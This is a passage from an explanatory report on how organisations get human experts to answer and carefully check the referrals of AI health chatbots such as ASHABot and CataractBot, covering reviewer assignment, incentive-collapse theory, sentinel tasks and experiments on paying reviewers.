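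*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes experiments at Meta, where engineers could send a code change to a whole team for review. For a random half of 12,500 authors, the software also assigned these team requests to an individual, picked at random from the three most suitable reviewers. Their changes spent 11.6% less time waiting for or undergoing review. Reviewers spent about as long on each change as before, so they don't seem to have rushed. One engineer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work, but changes that already had an individual reviewer took no longer than before.

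This is the closest evidence for assigning AI referrals to a named expert with others as backup, but it comes from people whose paid job includes reviewing and who work with the author. The effect was also modest. The same percentage reduction would cut the average ANM reply time on ASHABot from 31 hours to about 27. Naming an expert might help more where most requests get no response, or less where experts have no reason to respond.

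The system's choice of expert also matters. In another of Meta's experiments, the software moved less busy reviewers up its list of suggestions. Authors then chose the top name for 20% of changes instead of 30%, because they skipped people who were free but unsuitable. A patient or an ASHA can't skip an unsuitable expert, so the chatbot has to choose a suitable one.

A personal connection may also help. In *Avoiding the Diffusion of Responsibility in Social Networking Groups*, Feng, Hu and colleagues (2023) had members of real WeChat groups ask for help winning a reward, either by asking the whole group or by tagging one person. Tagging had a stronger effect on how responsible people felt when they were close to the sender, and people who felt responsible helped more. Clicking a link for a friend is very different from answering a medical question, but the finding fits the contrast between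 CataractBot's doctors, who answered their own patients, and ASHABot's ANMs, who didn't know who was asking.

### Saying "I don't know"

There is much less evidence on whether experts will admit uncertainty to an AI system. It comes mainly from the ASHABot interviews, in which most ANMs said they ignored questions they couldn't answer.

They were reluctant to admit only in writing that they didn't know an answer. Most said they didn't hesitate to ask other people for help with a question. They had some reason to be careful. One ASHA told Ramjee and colleagues that she had reported her ANM to a doctor for giving a deworming drug too early in a pregnancy. ASHAs who got different answers from the bot and their ANM tended to believe the bot. An ANM who wrote "I don't know" could expect some ASHAs to think even less of her knowledge.

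Many ASHAs, however, trusted the bot more when it said "I don't know". Users might give human experts the same credit, but an ANM has to work with these people for years, so she has more to lose than the bot if they don't. Doctors have higher standing, which could make it easier for them to admit they don't know, or harder if everybody expects them to know. The interviews with ten ANMs aren't enough to settle this.

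### Alternatives to silence

A private "not sure" button would let an expert decline with one tap, and the chatbot could ask someone else immediately instead of waiting for hours. Experts would have to believe the button was private, and ASHABot's promise of anonymity evidently wasn't convincing. It would help if the system used the tap only to redirect the question and didn't store the expert's name with it. None of the deployments described here tested such a button, and some experts would probably use it to avoid work.

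Separate buttons for "no time", "not sure" and "need more detail" would also help managers see why experts leave questions unanswered. The counts would not be fully reliable, because an expert who is embarrassed to be unsure may tap "no time" instead.

CataractBot's doctors could pass a question to a colleague. This is better than leaving it unanswered, but a medical question may then reach someone with less medical training. A system that allows this needs to restrict who can receive questions. It also needs a final recipient who must either answer or tell the user that no answer is coming.

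When a question lacks context, it is usually easiest to ask the user for it before the question reaches an expert. A chatbot could ask whether a dose is for the mother or the newborn, or how far along a pregnancy is. ASHABot did a little of this. When it couldn't answer a spoken question, it showed the ASHA its transcription so that she could correct and resend it. As a side effect, some ASHAs saw how often the transcriptions were wrong and stopped using voice messages for important questions. Language models also don't reliably detect missing context, so experts would still need a quick way to ask for it.

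The chatbot could also ask how urgent the question is. Of the questions ASHAs asked ASHABot, 59% were follow-ups that the bot had suggested, and ASHAs who had asked out of curiosity usually didn't mind getting no answer. An ANM might respond more readily if she knew that a patient was waiting.

### A second opinion or a faster reply

When only one expert answers a question, there is no second opinion to catch a mistake. Suppose that experts answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is then right about 90% of the time. Suppose also that a named expert answers 60 of 100 questions, and a backup answers 30 of the remaining 40. The success rates for the three-reply designs are those calculated above for 15 experts.

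| Invented design | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named expert with a backup | 72 | 18 | 10 |
| Three replies, experts count on each other | 65 | 7 | 28 |
| Three replies, experts act as if one were enough | 20 | 2 | 78 |

In the more favourable case, asking for three replies avoids 11 wrong answers and loses only seven right ones. That is worthwhile for questions about drug doses, especially if the user can phone a doctor when no answer comes. In the less favourable case, it avoids 16 wrong answers but loses 52 right ones, and most users would be better off with the named expert.

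Getting several opinions helps less when experts are more reliable, because there are fewer errors to catch, or when they share mistaken beliefs. The case for several opinions is therefore stronger with ANMs than with surgeons.

Waiting for three replies also takes as long as the slowest expert. A chatbot could instead send the first reply at once, marked as one person's opinion, and ask a second expert to check it afterwards. This suits questions where a correction the next day does little harm, such as which hospitals offer free treatment, but not questions about a dose the patient will take tonight.

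## Why does it cost more to keep reviewers attentive as AI improves?

A log shows when an expert has ignored a question, but not whether she read an answer before approving it. Because an organisation can't see how carefully its reviewers work, the obvious option is to pay them for correct results.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that keeping reviewers attentive gets more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. If the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything turns in nearly perfect work and earns nearly the full reward. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, firms may respond by delaying better AI, letting it run unreviewed and accepting the occasional failure, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. These are predictions about what rational managers would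 do, not observations of real firms.

### The price of a careful check

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives the paradox from a model in which the AI gets an answer wrong with probability p and the reviewer chooses effort e between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, she catches and corrects an AI error with probability e, and her effort lowers her utility by e²/2, so each extra bit of attention is harder than the last. She cares only about money and effort, and the organisation sees only whether the final answer is correct.

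Suppose she earns R for each correct answer. An answer ends up wrong only if the AI errs and she misses the error, so her expected gain per answer is

R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate Rp and costs her at the rate e. She therefore stops at e = Rp, or at full effort if Rp is more than 1. To get an effort of 0.5, the organisation has to set R at 0.5/p. With amounts in dollars, that gives:

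| AI answers that are wrong | Pay per correct answer | Average pay per answer, effort 0.5 | Average pay per answer, approving everything | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $95 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $49.50 | $9,950 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $499.50 | $999,500 |

In each row, checking earns the reviewer 25 cents more per answer than approving everything, and takes effort she values at 12.5 cents. She would receive the rest of her pay even if she approved everything, because it is for answers the AI got right.

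Some of the increase in the last column would happen under any payment scheme, because the reviewer reads more answers for each error she finds. If the organisation could see her effort and pay her exactly 12.5 cents per answer for it, each caught error would cost $2.50, $25 and $250. Each time errors become ten times as rare, the cost of catching one rises tenfold if the organisation pays for effort and roughly a hundredfold if it pays for accuracy.

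If the organisation leaves the pay at $5, a better AI can make the results worse. When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer puts in full effort and catches every error. When it is wrong 10% of the time, she catches only half the errors, and 50 of every 1,000 final answers are wrong. Further improvement does help. At an error rate of 1%, she catches only one error in 20, but fewer than ten of every 1,000 final answers are wrong.

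### Two theorems about paying for accuracy

As AI errors become rare, pay that depends only on accuracy must grow without limit to keep reviewers attentive. Yin and colleagues call this general problem incentive collapse and prove it in two forms.

If pay rises by the same amount for each correct answer and the reviewer values every dollar equally, the expected pay per answer must be at least C/p, where the constant C depends on how much effort the organisation wants. The table shows this pattern.

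Their other theorem covers any pay rule that depends only on which final answers are correct, provided that more correct answers never reduce pay. Bonuses for reaching a target are one example. For a reviewer who values every dollar equally, expected pay must grow at least as fast as log(1/p), where p is the error rate. This minimum grows much more slowly than 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold and log(1/p) only threefold. But the minimum still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

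The theorem also covers some standard quality checks, which don't solve the problem. If an organisation spot-checks a random sample of answers, a reviewer who approves everything will pass, because the AI will have got nearly all of them right. If it pays two reviewers when they agree, two people who approve everything will always be paid.

The proof requires a single pay rule to keep reviewers attentive at every error rate. The reward for a small gain in accuracy must therefore be larger the closer accuracy is to 100%, and adding up these rewards gives the logarithm. An organisation that rewrites its rule whenever the AI improves can do better.

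For example, suppose the AI is wrong once in 1,000 answers, and the reviewer gets $824 only if a batch of 1,000 final answers contains no errors. Her chance of being paid is 61% if her effort is 0.5 and 37% if she approves everything. In the model, her best choice is an effort of 0.5, and the organisation pays an average of 50 cents per answer instead of $500. If the AI made a tenth as many errors, the organisation could make the batch ten times as large and still pay about 50 cents per answer on average.

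This contract has other problems. A reviewer who does what the organisation wants still loses the whole payment four times in ten, so anyone who dislikes risk would demand higher pay. The organisation also has to find out whether all 1,000 answers are correct, and if it could do that cheaply, it wouldn't need the reviewer.

The organisation could also pay the reviewer for corrections instead of correct answers. A $500 reward for each real error she fixes produces the same effort at the same error rate. She fixes one error in 2,000 answers, so the reward costs an average of 25 cents per answer. Neither theorem applies, because this reward depends on whether the AI was wrong. The organisation only has to check the answers she changed. But few people will stay alert for a reward that comes once every 2,000 answers, and some may start changing answers that were already correct.

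### Planting errors to reward attention

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, which are items with a known AI error that the organisation places in the reviewer's queue. She earns a bonus b for each one she corrects. If a share ρ of her items are sentinels, and she can't tell which, her expected bonus per item is ρbe, and she chooses

e = ρb

This formula does not include the AI's error rate, so with 5% sentinels and a $10 bonus, her effort is 0.5 whether the AI is wrong one time in ten or one time in a million. In 1,000 items she sees 50 sentinels, corrects about 25 and earns about $250, or 25 cents per item. Because she has to read everything with the same care, she also catches half of the real errors. At an AI error rate of 0.1%, the bonuses come to about $530 per real error caught, compared with nearly a million dollars when she earns a fee for each correct answer.

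The scheme depends on how well the organisation hides the planted errors. It can make a sentinel by altering a correct AI answer, which is easy to do in large numbers but can produce mistakes that the AI would never make. It can also reuse an old answer that the AI got wrong and a person corrected. Such a sentinel looks like any other mistake, but the supply is limited. CataractBot's experts corrected about 300 answers in 24 weeks, so a hospital could build a modest stock, though it would have to leave out cases in which doctors merely disagreed.

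Imperfectly disguised sentinels still give the reviewer an incentive to check ordinary items, but a weaker one. If the sentinels are recognisable enough that she thinks an ordinary-looking item has a 4% chance of being one, her effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. She ignores ordinary items only if she can spot every sentinel before doing any work. Yin and colleagues point out that a slightly unnatural error still works if she has to read the whole text to find it, since in proofreading the reading takes longer than the correction. With numerical answers, a careful expert may reasonably accept a small change, while a large one makes the sentinel easy to recognise.

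Sentinels also add to the workload. The hypothetical reviewer described earlier spends 120 minutes a day on 200 answers, taking half a minute to read each one and two more minutes to rewrite each one she rejects. Adding ten sentinels would take her another 25 minutes if she corrected them all. The organisation could cut this to five minutes by revealing each sentinel as soon as she rejected it, but this would also teach her what sentinels look like.

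A live system must keep planted errors away from users. This is easy when reviewers check answers before users see them, but CataractBot's patients see answers before a doctor has checked them. A hospital could therefore only plant errors in answers to invented patients, and doctors would spend time checking answers that no real patient had asked for.

Doctors might not easily forgive being tested with planted errors, or sentinels. If 5% of answers are sentinels and the AI is wrong once in 1,000 answers, a reviewer sees more than 50 planted errors for every real one, and she may come to see the job as an endless exam. ASHABot's ANMs already feared exposing gaps in their knowledge, and hidden tests with recorded scores would give them more reason to ignore the system. An organisation could tell reviewers that the queue contains sentinels, which is already an assumption of the model, and use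 the results only to pay bonuses.

The bonus scheme also has to avoid rewarding reviewers for rejecting answers indiscriminately. A reviewer who only has to press "No" to earn the bonus could press it every time. Requiring her to supply the right correction prevents this, as does deducting something for each correct answer she rejects.

### Do sentinel tasks work?

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme with simulated reviewers. In their main example, an organisation wants to estimate what share of Americans approved of Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election. It has AI predictions for everyone and can afford human labels for some. Using sentinel tasks and a matching choice of which cases to label cost about 80% less than the comparison methods for the same precision. The saving was about 70% in a similar exercise with protein data.

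The researchers programmed the simulated reviewers to follow the formula e = ρb. The savings are therefore estimates of what the scheme is worth if people respond to bonuses as the theory assumes, which the simulation doesn't test. The researchers also simulated reviewers who responded at only a quarter to three-quarters of the expected strength, and their method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. This is reassuring about errors in setting the bonus, but the simulation doesn't include resentment or cheating.

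The budget savings are also for statistical estimates, so they wouldn't carry over directly to a health chatbot. A survey organisation can tolerate some wrong labels if it knows how common they are, because it can correct the average, but that doesn't help a patient who gets a wrong answer.

### The recruiters who "fell asleep at the wheel"

The best-known experiment on this problem, reported in Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, is older than most current AI tools. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters on a freelance platform. They charged $40.25 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to deserve an interview. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how the applicants had scored.

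He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, a "bad" one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. They knew how accurate their AI was. After 12 practice applications, in which they learned whether each decision was correct, they judged the remaining 32 without feedback. The main results leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

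Recruiters with the good AI followed its advice more often than those with the bad AI. They also spent less time on each application and opened fewer of its sections, though the difference in time was clearer. This fits the formula e = Rp, in which reviewers make less effort when there are fewer errors to catch.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Dell’Acqua measured it both as the share of correct decisions and on a ten-point scale that gave extra credit for being confident and right. The bad AI's recruiters did better on both, but the difference was statistically significant only on the ten-point scale. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the shares of correct decisions from the paper's regression results:

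| AI support | AI alone | Recruiter with that support |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% |
| "Bad" AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| "Good" AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The gap between the two groups with AI is one percentage point. Collins doubts that it would replicate, because the result on the ten-point scale was only just statistically significant and the treatment was weak. Apart from the percentages, the instructions differed mainly in phrases such as "performing very well" and "performing well". He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none, but Dell'Acqua's own estimates show that any AI support helped on average.

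The larger gap in the table is between the good AI alone, at 85%, and the recruiters who used it, at 74%. In the model by Yin and colleagues, a reviewer can miss an error but never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. These recruiters must have done that to many correct answers. Closer attention might have made their results worse, and Collins would rather remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

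Reviewers' wrong corrections matter more as AI improves. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 1,000 answers, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but also wrongly changes 1% of its correct answers. She introduces about 20 errors for each one she fixes, so no bonus for effort would make her review worthwhile. Expert reviewers of medical answers may be better placed than the recruiters, who were guessing at mathematical ability from a CV, because medical experts often know things about the patient that the AI doesn't. An organisation should still measure how many correct answers its reviewers wrongly change before it pays them to review more carefully.

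Recruiters who described themselves as experienced in hiring did better than the others with the bad AI, but worse with the good and perfect ones. They seem to have relied more on their own judgement, which helps only when it can improve on the AI's.

Dell'Acqua's theoretical model, like the example with pay fixed at $5, implies that joint accuracy can first fall and then rise as the AI improves. But his experiment compared error rates of 15% and 25%. Reviewers still find plenty to correct at those rates, so the results don't show how people behave when one answer in 1,000 is wrong. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the HBS AI Institute's look back at the work, stresses that he did not recommend using worse AI.

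### Should people put in less effort when AI is good?

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) is the closest later study, though its design differs from Dell'Acqua's. People put in less effort when the AI was confident about a case, yet they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's predictions. Showing people these predictions added almost nothing beyond the benefit of dividing up the cases this way.

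This policy also lowers the cost of attention, because the fee required depends on the error rate among the answers a reviewer sees. Suppose 1,000 answers contain ten errors, and the AI can pick out 50 doubtful answers that include eight of them. The error rate among these 50 is 16%, so a fee of about $3.13 per correct answer is enough for an effort of 0.5. The reviewer catches four errors for about $144. If she had to review all 1,000 answers, she would catch five for nearly $50,000. However, under the cheaper design, the two errors outside the 50 reach users unreviewed. Knowledge at Wharton similarly advises firms to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

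Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, use a theoretical model to show that a worker can put less effort into each item and still achieve more overall. With limited time, she can use better AI to finish more projects, and her total performance keeps improving if she judges the AI's ability correctly. If she overestimates it, she withdraws too much effort, and a better system can produce worse results. If she underestimates it, performance improves more slowly.

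Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew the AI's true error rate, but those with the good AI still did no better. Knowing a percentage may not be enough to change how people work, even though this account implies that telling reviewers the rate should prevent much of the damage.

Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes an earlier, related theory by Susan Athey and two colleagues that a firm may sometimes do better to leave decisions to people even when the AI would decide better. Their reasoning is that people who have the final word are more motivated to pay attention.

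### Reputation, fines and hourly pay

Real reviewers care about more than money and effort. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American remote workers to sort images into categories with the help of AI recommendations. An HR evaluator's feedback affected their chances of a contract extension. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker had been and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI. Those workers followed the AI less and performed worse.

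They seem to have sacrificed accuracy to look less dependent on the AI. Money may still have played a part, since they could reasonably fear that an evaluator who disapproved of relying on AI would refuse the extension. Either way, the result suggests that if organisations track how often each reviewer approves the AI's answers, reviewers may start rejecting correct answers to show that they are paying attention.

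Effort is also partly observable. Software can record how long an answer stays on the screen and whether the reviewer opened the source documents, much as Dell'Acqua recorded time and clicks. An organisation can then pay for time, which avoids the enormous accuracy bonuses. But a reviewer can leave an answer open without reading it, so time records are better for catching someone who approves 100 answers in five minutes than for confirming that a slower colleague was thinking.

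The theorems also assume that pay is never negative. Fines would solve the problem in theory. At an error rate of 0.1%, a $500 fine for each missed error produces an effort of 0.5, and the reviewer pays an average of 25 cents per answer in fines. A fee of 38 cents per answer would cover both the fines and her effort. But a single missed error would cancel her fees from more than 1,300 answers, and hardly anyone would accept such a contract.

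### Can duty or liability replace the bonus?

In the model, professional duty can keep effort up without any bonus, but this depends on what the reviewer feels obliged to do. Suppose a nurse feels that signing an answer she hasn't read would be wrong, whatever it contains. If that feeling is worth v dollars per unit of effort, she chooses e = v + Rp. With v at 0.5, her effort is at least 0.5 even if R is zero and the AI is almost perfect.

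If she cares instead about preventing harm, and values each corrected error at m dollars, she chooses e = (R + m)p. Her effort then falls as errors become rare, as it does with accuracy pay, but it may fall slowly. An effort of 0.5 at an error rate of 0.1% requires m to be $500, and a doctor may well value saving her own patient from a serious injury at far more than that. She is less likely to put such a high value on correcting a wrong visiting hour.

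A Knowledge at Wharton article warns that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This may be true, but the article was partly generated by AI and bases the conclusion on theory. CataractBot's doctors checked answers without extra pay, but this doesn't settle the question, because they marked about 15% of the medical answers wrong or incomplete and so were often reminded that checking was useful.

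Legal liability works like a fine that somebody else imposes. If one missed error in 1,000 leads to a claim that costs the reviewer $50,000, each missed error costs her $50 on average. This liability produces an effort of 0.5 when the AI's error rate is 1%, but only 0.05 when it is 0.1%. The expected cost of a missed error may also be lower when the AI made the mistake first, since mock jurors were slightly more lenient in such cases.

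If the reviewer is held liable, the organisation doesn't have to pay a bonus, but the cost shifts to her. In this example, at the 1% error rate, she loses an average of 25 cents per answer through claims and spends another 12.5 cents' worth of effort trying to avoid them. A salaried doctor may accept this as part of the job, but a volunteer can avoid both the claims and the effort by not reviewing.

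## Does paying reviewers lead to more and better reviews?

Pay can bring in people who would otherwise not take part. Hillenbrand and colleagues hired online workers in Germany, who were far more likely to do a second round of ratings for a bonus than without one. Whether paid reviews are also better depends on what the organisation pays for. It can pay for time set aside, for each answer, for each correct answer, or for independent judgement, where the reviewer works out her own answer instead of accepting the AI's.

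| Paid for | What it rewards | How a reviewer can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time set aside | Being available | Working slowly, or doing something else |
| Each answer | Volume | Approving answers unread, sending filler, avoiding hard questions |
| Each correct answer | Agreement with whoever marks the answers | Approving everything a reliable AI wrote, or guessing what the marker wants |
| Independent judgement | Not taking the AI's word for it | Copying the AI's answer and claiming it as her own |

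Paying ANMs for each message would have been especially problematic at ASHABot. At a hypothetical rate of 10 rupees, their 788 messages would have cost 7,880 rupees, or about 415 for each of the 19 consensus answers. An ANM would have earned as much for a greeting as for a list of side effects. The designers could have paid only for replies used in a consensus answer, but then an ANM's income would have depended on whether two colleagues also replied.

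A fee also gives ANMs a reason to guess when they don't know the answer. Most ANMs ignored such questions when they weren't paid. If the question is about a drug dose, no answer may well be better than a guess.

Paying for time avoids these problems because experts earn as much for an hour on hard questions as for an hour on easy ones. But the organisation then also pays for quiet days, a risk the expert bears when the fee is per answer. The organisation still has to find out whether anyone is reading the answers.

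### Why accept an AI that is worse than you?

Paying for correct answers has a flaw even when the reviewer knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) explain this flaw with a simple model in *When Thinking Pays Off*. A reviewer sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the problem herself. She earns γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong. Solving the problem takes effort that she counts as a loss of λ. The AI is right with probability P_AI, and she would be right with probability P_H.

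Accepting gives her, on average,

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

and solving gives her

P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

She accepts if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is how much more accurate than the AI the reviewer must be for solving the task herself to be worth the effort. In an invented example, a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving takes 2 pence worth of effort. The term is then 2/6, or 33 percentage points. A reviewer who would be right 90% of the time still accepts answers from an AI that is right 60% of the time, because accepting earns her 3.6 pence on average and solving earns only 3.4 after effort.

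She isn't lazy, and she already knows the AI's error rate, so telling her more about it wouldn't help. Higher stakes would help. If a wrong answer also cost her 54 pence, the handicap would fall to about three points, and she would accept only an AI that was right at least 87% of the time. This may be why some professionals check carefully without a bonus, though few of them could say what a mistake would cost them.

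Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, for solving a problem independently and getting it right. The reviewer then accepts the AI's answer if

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The distortion disappears when the bonus θ equals λ/P_H. In the example, that is 2.2 pence for a problem she would get right 90% of the time and 4 pence for one she would get right half the time, so no single bonus removes the distortion for both.

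Suppose the organisation pays the reviewer 3 pence for any right answer and another 3 pence if she solved the problem herself. This bonus is too large for the easy problem, because solving it now earns her 3.4 pence on average after allowing for her effort, more than the 3 pence she would get by accepting the answer of an AI that is never wrong. She therefore does work that benefits no one else. The bonus is too small for the hard problem, because solving it earns her only 1 penny, so she still accepts the answer of an AI that is right 40% of the time, which earns her 1.2 pence.

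### What happened when people could earn the bonus?

Holstein and colleagues tested two kinds of bonus on 180 American residents from the online platform Prolific, split into three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They saw the AI's suggested category and its confidence level next to each photograph. They could accept the suggestion or choose to sort the photograph themselves, which hid the suggestion and showed a grid of all the categories.

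The researchers chose ten photographs that people and the AI found about equally hard, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which people did better. Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more:

- The baseline group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it.
- The static-bonus group earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the problem.
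- The dynamic-bonus group earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for solving, but only where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accepted the AI's suggestion | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
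| Accuracy where people and AI do equally well | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer suggestions, with reductions of 1.59 standard deviations for the static bonus and 1.34 for the dynamic one. But many participants chose to solve the problem and then gave the answer the AI had suggested. The rules didn't stop them from remembering the suggestion and clicking on that category. Some of these matches must be honest agreement, since two good answers to the same question will often be identical. However, several participants said they chose to solve problems to collect the bonus even when they agreed with the AI.

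The results for the photographs on which the AI did better also suggest copying. People in the dynamic group accepted its suggestion on 52% of these, compared with 73% in the baseline group, but were more accurate. They probably still used the suggestions without clicking "accept". A hospital that judged its doctors' independence by how often they accept AI answers could therefore overestimate it.

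Neither bonus changed overall accuracy much. The dynamic bonus raised it by one percentage point and the static bonus lowered it by about one, each roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The paper reports both differences as highly significant, which is hard to believe with 60 people per group. An ordinary comparison of two groups that size that differ by 0.09 standard deviations gives a t-value of about 0.5, but the paper reports 5.04. Significance usually requires a t-value of at least about 2. Even the most promising result, the gain of more than seven points where people do better than the AI, is a quarter of a standard deviation and would give a t-value of only about 1.4.

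With the dynamic bonus, accuracy rose by 1.3 points on photographs where a bonus was available and by 1.0 points on the others. Holstein and colleagues argue that the bonus worked by directing effort to the right photographs, because only the first increase was significant, but there is hardly any difference between the two increases to explain.

The dynamic group also completed the fewest photographs. The difference from the static group was significant, but the difference from the baseline group could be chance. Multiplying completed photographs by accuracy gives roughly 15 correct answers per person in the five minutes for the dynamic group, 16 for the baseline group and 17 for the static group. People in the dynamic group also found the work more demanding. An organisation with a long queue might reasonably prefer the baseline.

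These participants were not experts. They had no patients, no professional reputation to protect and no other job waiting, and they worked for a few minutes. Like busy reviewers, though, they had less time for the next item if they spent longer on the current one. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to what a bonus literally pays for, but weak evidence that a bonus for independence leads to better decisions.

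For a medical chatbot, a more serious weakness of the dynamic bonus is that it pays nothing extra for checking the AI's confident answers, so a confident mistake gets no more scrutiny than before, and possibly less. The ordinary reward was also halved to pay for the bonus, which in the model doubles the handicap on the reviewer's own judgement wherever no bonus is available. Sentinel tasks don't have this weakness, because a planted error can appear in any answer.

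Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's would prevent copying. It would also lose most of the time an AI draft saves, so it is probably worth doing only for a sample of answers or for the most dangerous ones.

### Paying for careful work when there is no right answer

Sometimes an organisation can't pay for correct answers because nobody knows which answers are correct. To train language models, AI companies hire annotators to choose the better of two replies, but two careful annotators may choose differently. Expert reviewers can disagree too. CataractBot's doctors gave different advice on when patients could wash their hair. If a bonus had depended on matching one doctor's advice, the other would have missed out on it.

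In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who treats some share of her items carefully and decides the rest by tossing a coin. A company that wants to know that share would usually compare her choices with an expert's. Their alternative, self-consistency monitoring, checks how consistently she agrees with herself.

The first method, comparing an annotator's choices with an expert's, can be slow. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B. A careful annotator and a careful expert would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while an annotator who tosses a coin would agree with the expert 50% of the time. The company would need to compare about 150 items before that gap reached two standard errors. If a careful annotator who sees the same pair twice makes the same choice 95% of the time, about five repeated items would be enough to distinguish her from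 someone tossing a coin.

These figures are invented, and they assume that careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer reply is perfectly consistent but may not have read either one. Paying for consistency would also encourage annotators to remember their earlier choices or write them down. Repeating items after a long gap and changing the order of the replies would make those choices harder to reuse, but would not catch someone who always picks the longer reply.

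Once the company has a measure of care, it can pay in two simple ways. In a two-level contract, the annotator gets a bonus if her measured quality passes a threshold. In a linear contract, her pay rises steadily with her measured quality. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company sees exactly how careful she is. If it checks n items, and each check reveals an amount of information I about her care, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to

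1/√(I × n × log n) for the two-level contract, and 1/(I × n) for the linear one.

If the company checks 400 items instead of 100, the loss falls to a quarter of its size under the linear contract, but only to about 44% under the two-level contract. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can make the loss shrink at a faster rate than the linear one does. Annotators who are well above or far below a threshold have little reason to work harder.

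The result depends on annotators being able to adjust their care by any small amount. An earlier analysis by Frick and colleagues, which assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort, found the two-level contract best. A reviewer who either reads an answer or doesn't may be closer to that case, while one who decides how many source documents to open is closer to the case of small adjustments.

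For expert reviewers, the more useful lesson is probably that better monitoring and better contracts work together. In both formulas, doubling the information from each check reduces the loss about as much as doubling the number of checks. Paying for measured care also avoids incentive collapse, because the measure doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong. These results concern only effort, but Liu and colleagues note that poor annotations also come from exhaustion and lack of expertise. A bonus may make an exhausted reviewer work even longer.

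Reviewers' effective pay also depends on which time counts as work. In 2025, workers in California sued companies that supply annotated data to AI developers, alleging that the companies had misclassified them as independent contractors and left some of their working time unpaid. Under almost any fee per task, someone has to bear the cost of time spent reading instructions, taking qualification tests and waiting for tasks. If an annotator earns $40 an hour for ten hours of tasks but spends another two and a half unpaid hours on these activities, she earns $32 an hour overall. That difference may decide whether the work is worth doing for an expert with a well-paid profession.

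### Answering questions as a job

When Ramjee and colleagues suggested paying ASHABot's experts, they pointed to an earlier health messaging service in India. *Mobile Health and the Social Organization of Care in the Global South* (Karusala, 2022) appears to describe the same service. Nurses at district hospitals taught families how to care for mothers and newborns, and families could afterwards send questions on WhatsApp. The non-profit that ran the service employed other nurses, called medical support executives, to answer the questions.

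This precedent is rather different from a fee per answer. Answering questions was the nurses' main task, whereas an ANM has to fit it around a full day of other work. According to Karusala, better working conditions and the feeling of helping families were significant attractions for the nurses. The South African service MomConnect also has dedicated nurses who answer mothers' questions.

*Medical Support Executive*, a job advertisement from the health organisation Noora Health, gives some idea of what such a post involves. The duties are to answer patients' questions, pass on urgent ones, audit other people's answers, help build a knowledge base and phone users to find out what they need. The post for Bangladesh puts staff on a "16/7 roster", presumably sixteen hours a day, seven days a week. With a roster, staff know who should answer and when, which the ANMs never knew. The phone calls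 would also have helped the ANM who couldn't answer a question about walking in pregnancy without knowing more about the patient.

Dedicated staff may cost less than one would expect. Answering the estimated 8,200 referrals from ASHABot's first 50,000 questions would take about 1,370 hours at an assumed ten minutes each, which is less than a year's work for one full-time nurse. Getting three answers to each referral would take a little over two nurses. They would need to cover evenings and holidays, and they would be unable to answer some questions. But hiring them looks fairly cheap compared with sending repeated prompts to a large pool of ANMs, most of whom ignore the prompts.

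Using a central team instead of ANMs would also lose the ANMs' knowledge of the local clinics and of the ASHA who is asking. Most of the ANMs in the trial said they had learned from answering, and they would miss that chance to learn if a central team answered instead. ASHAs might turn to their own supervisors less.

### Can doctors bill for it?

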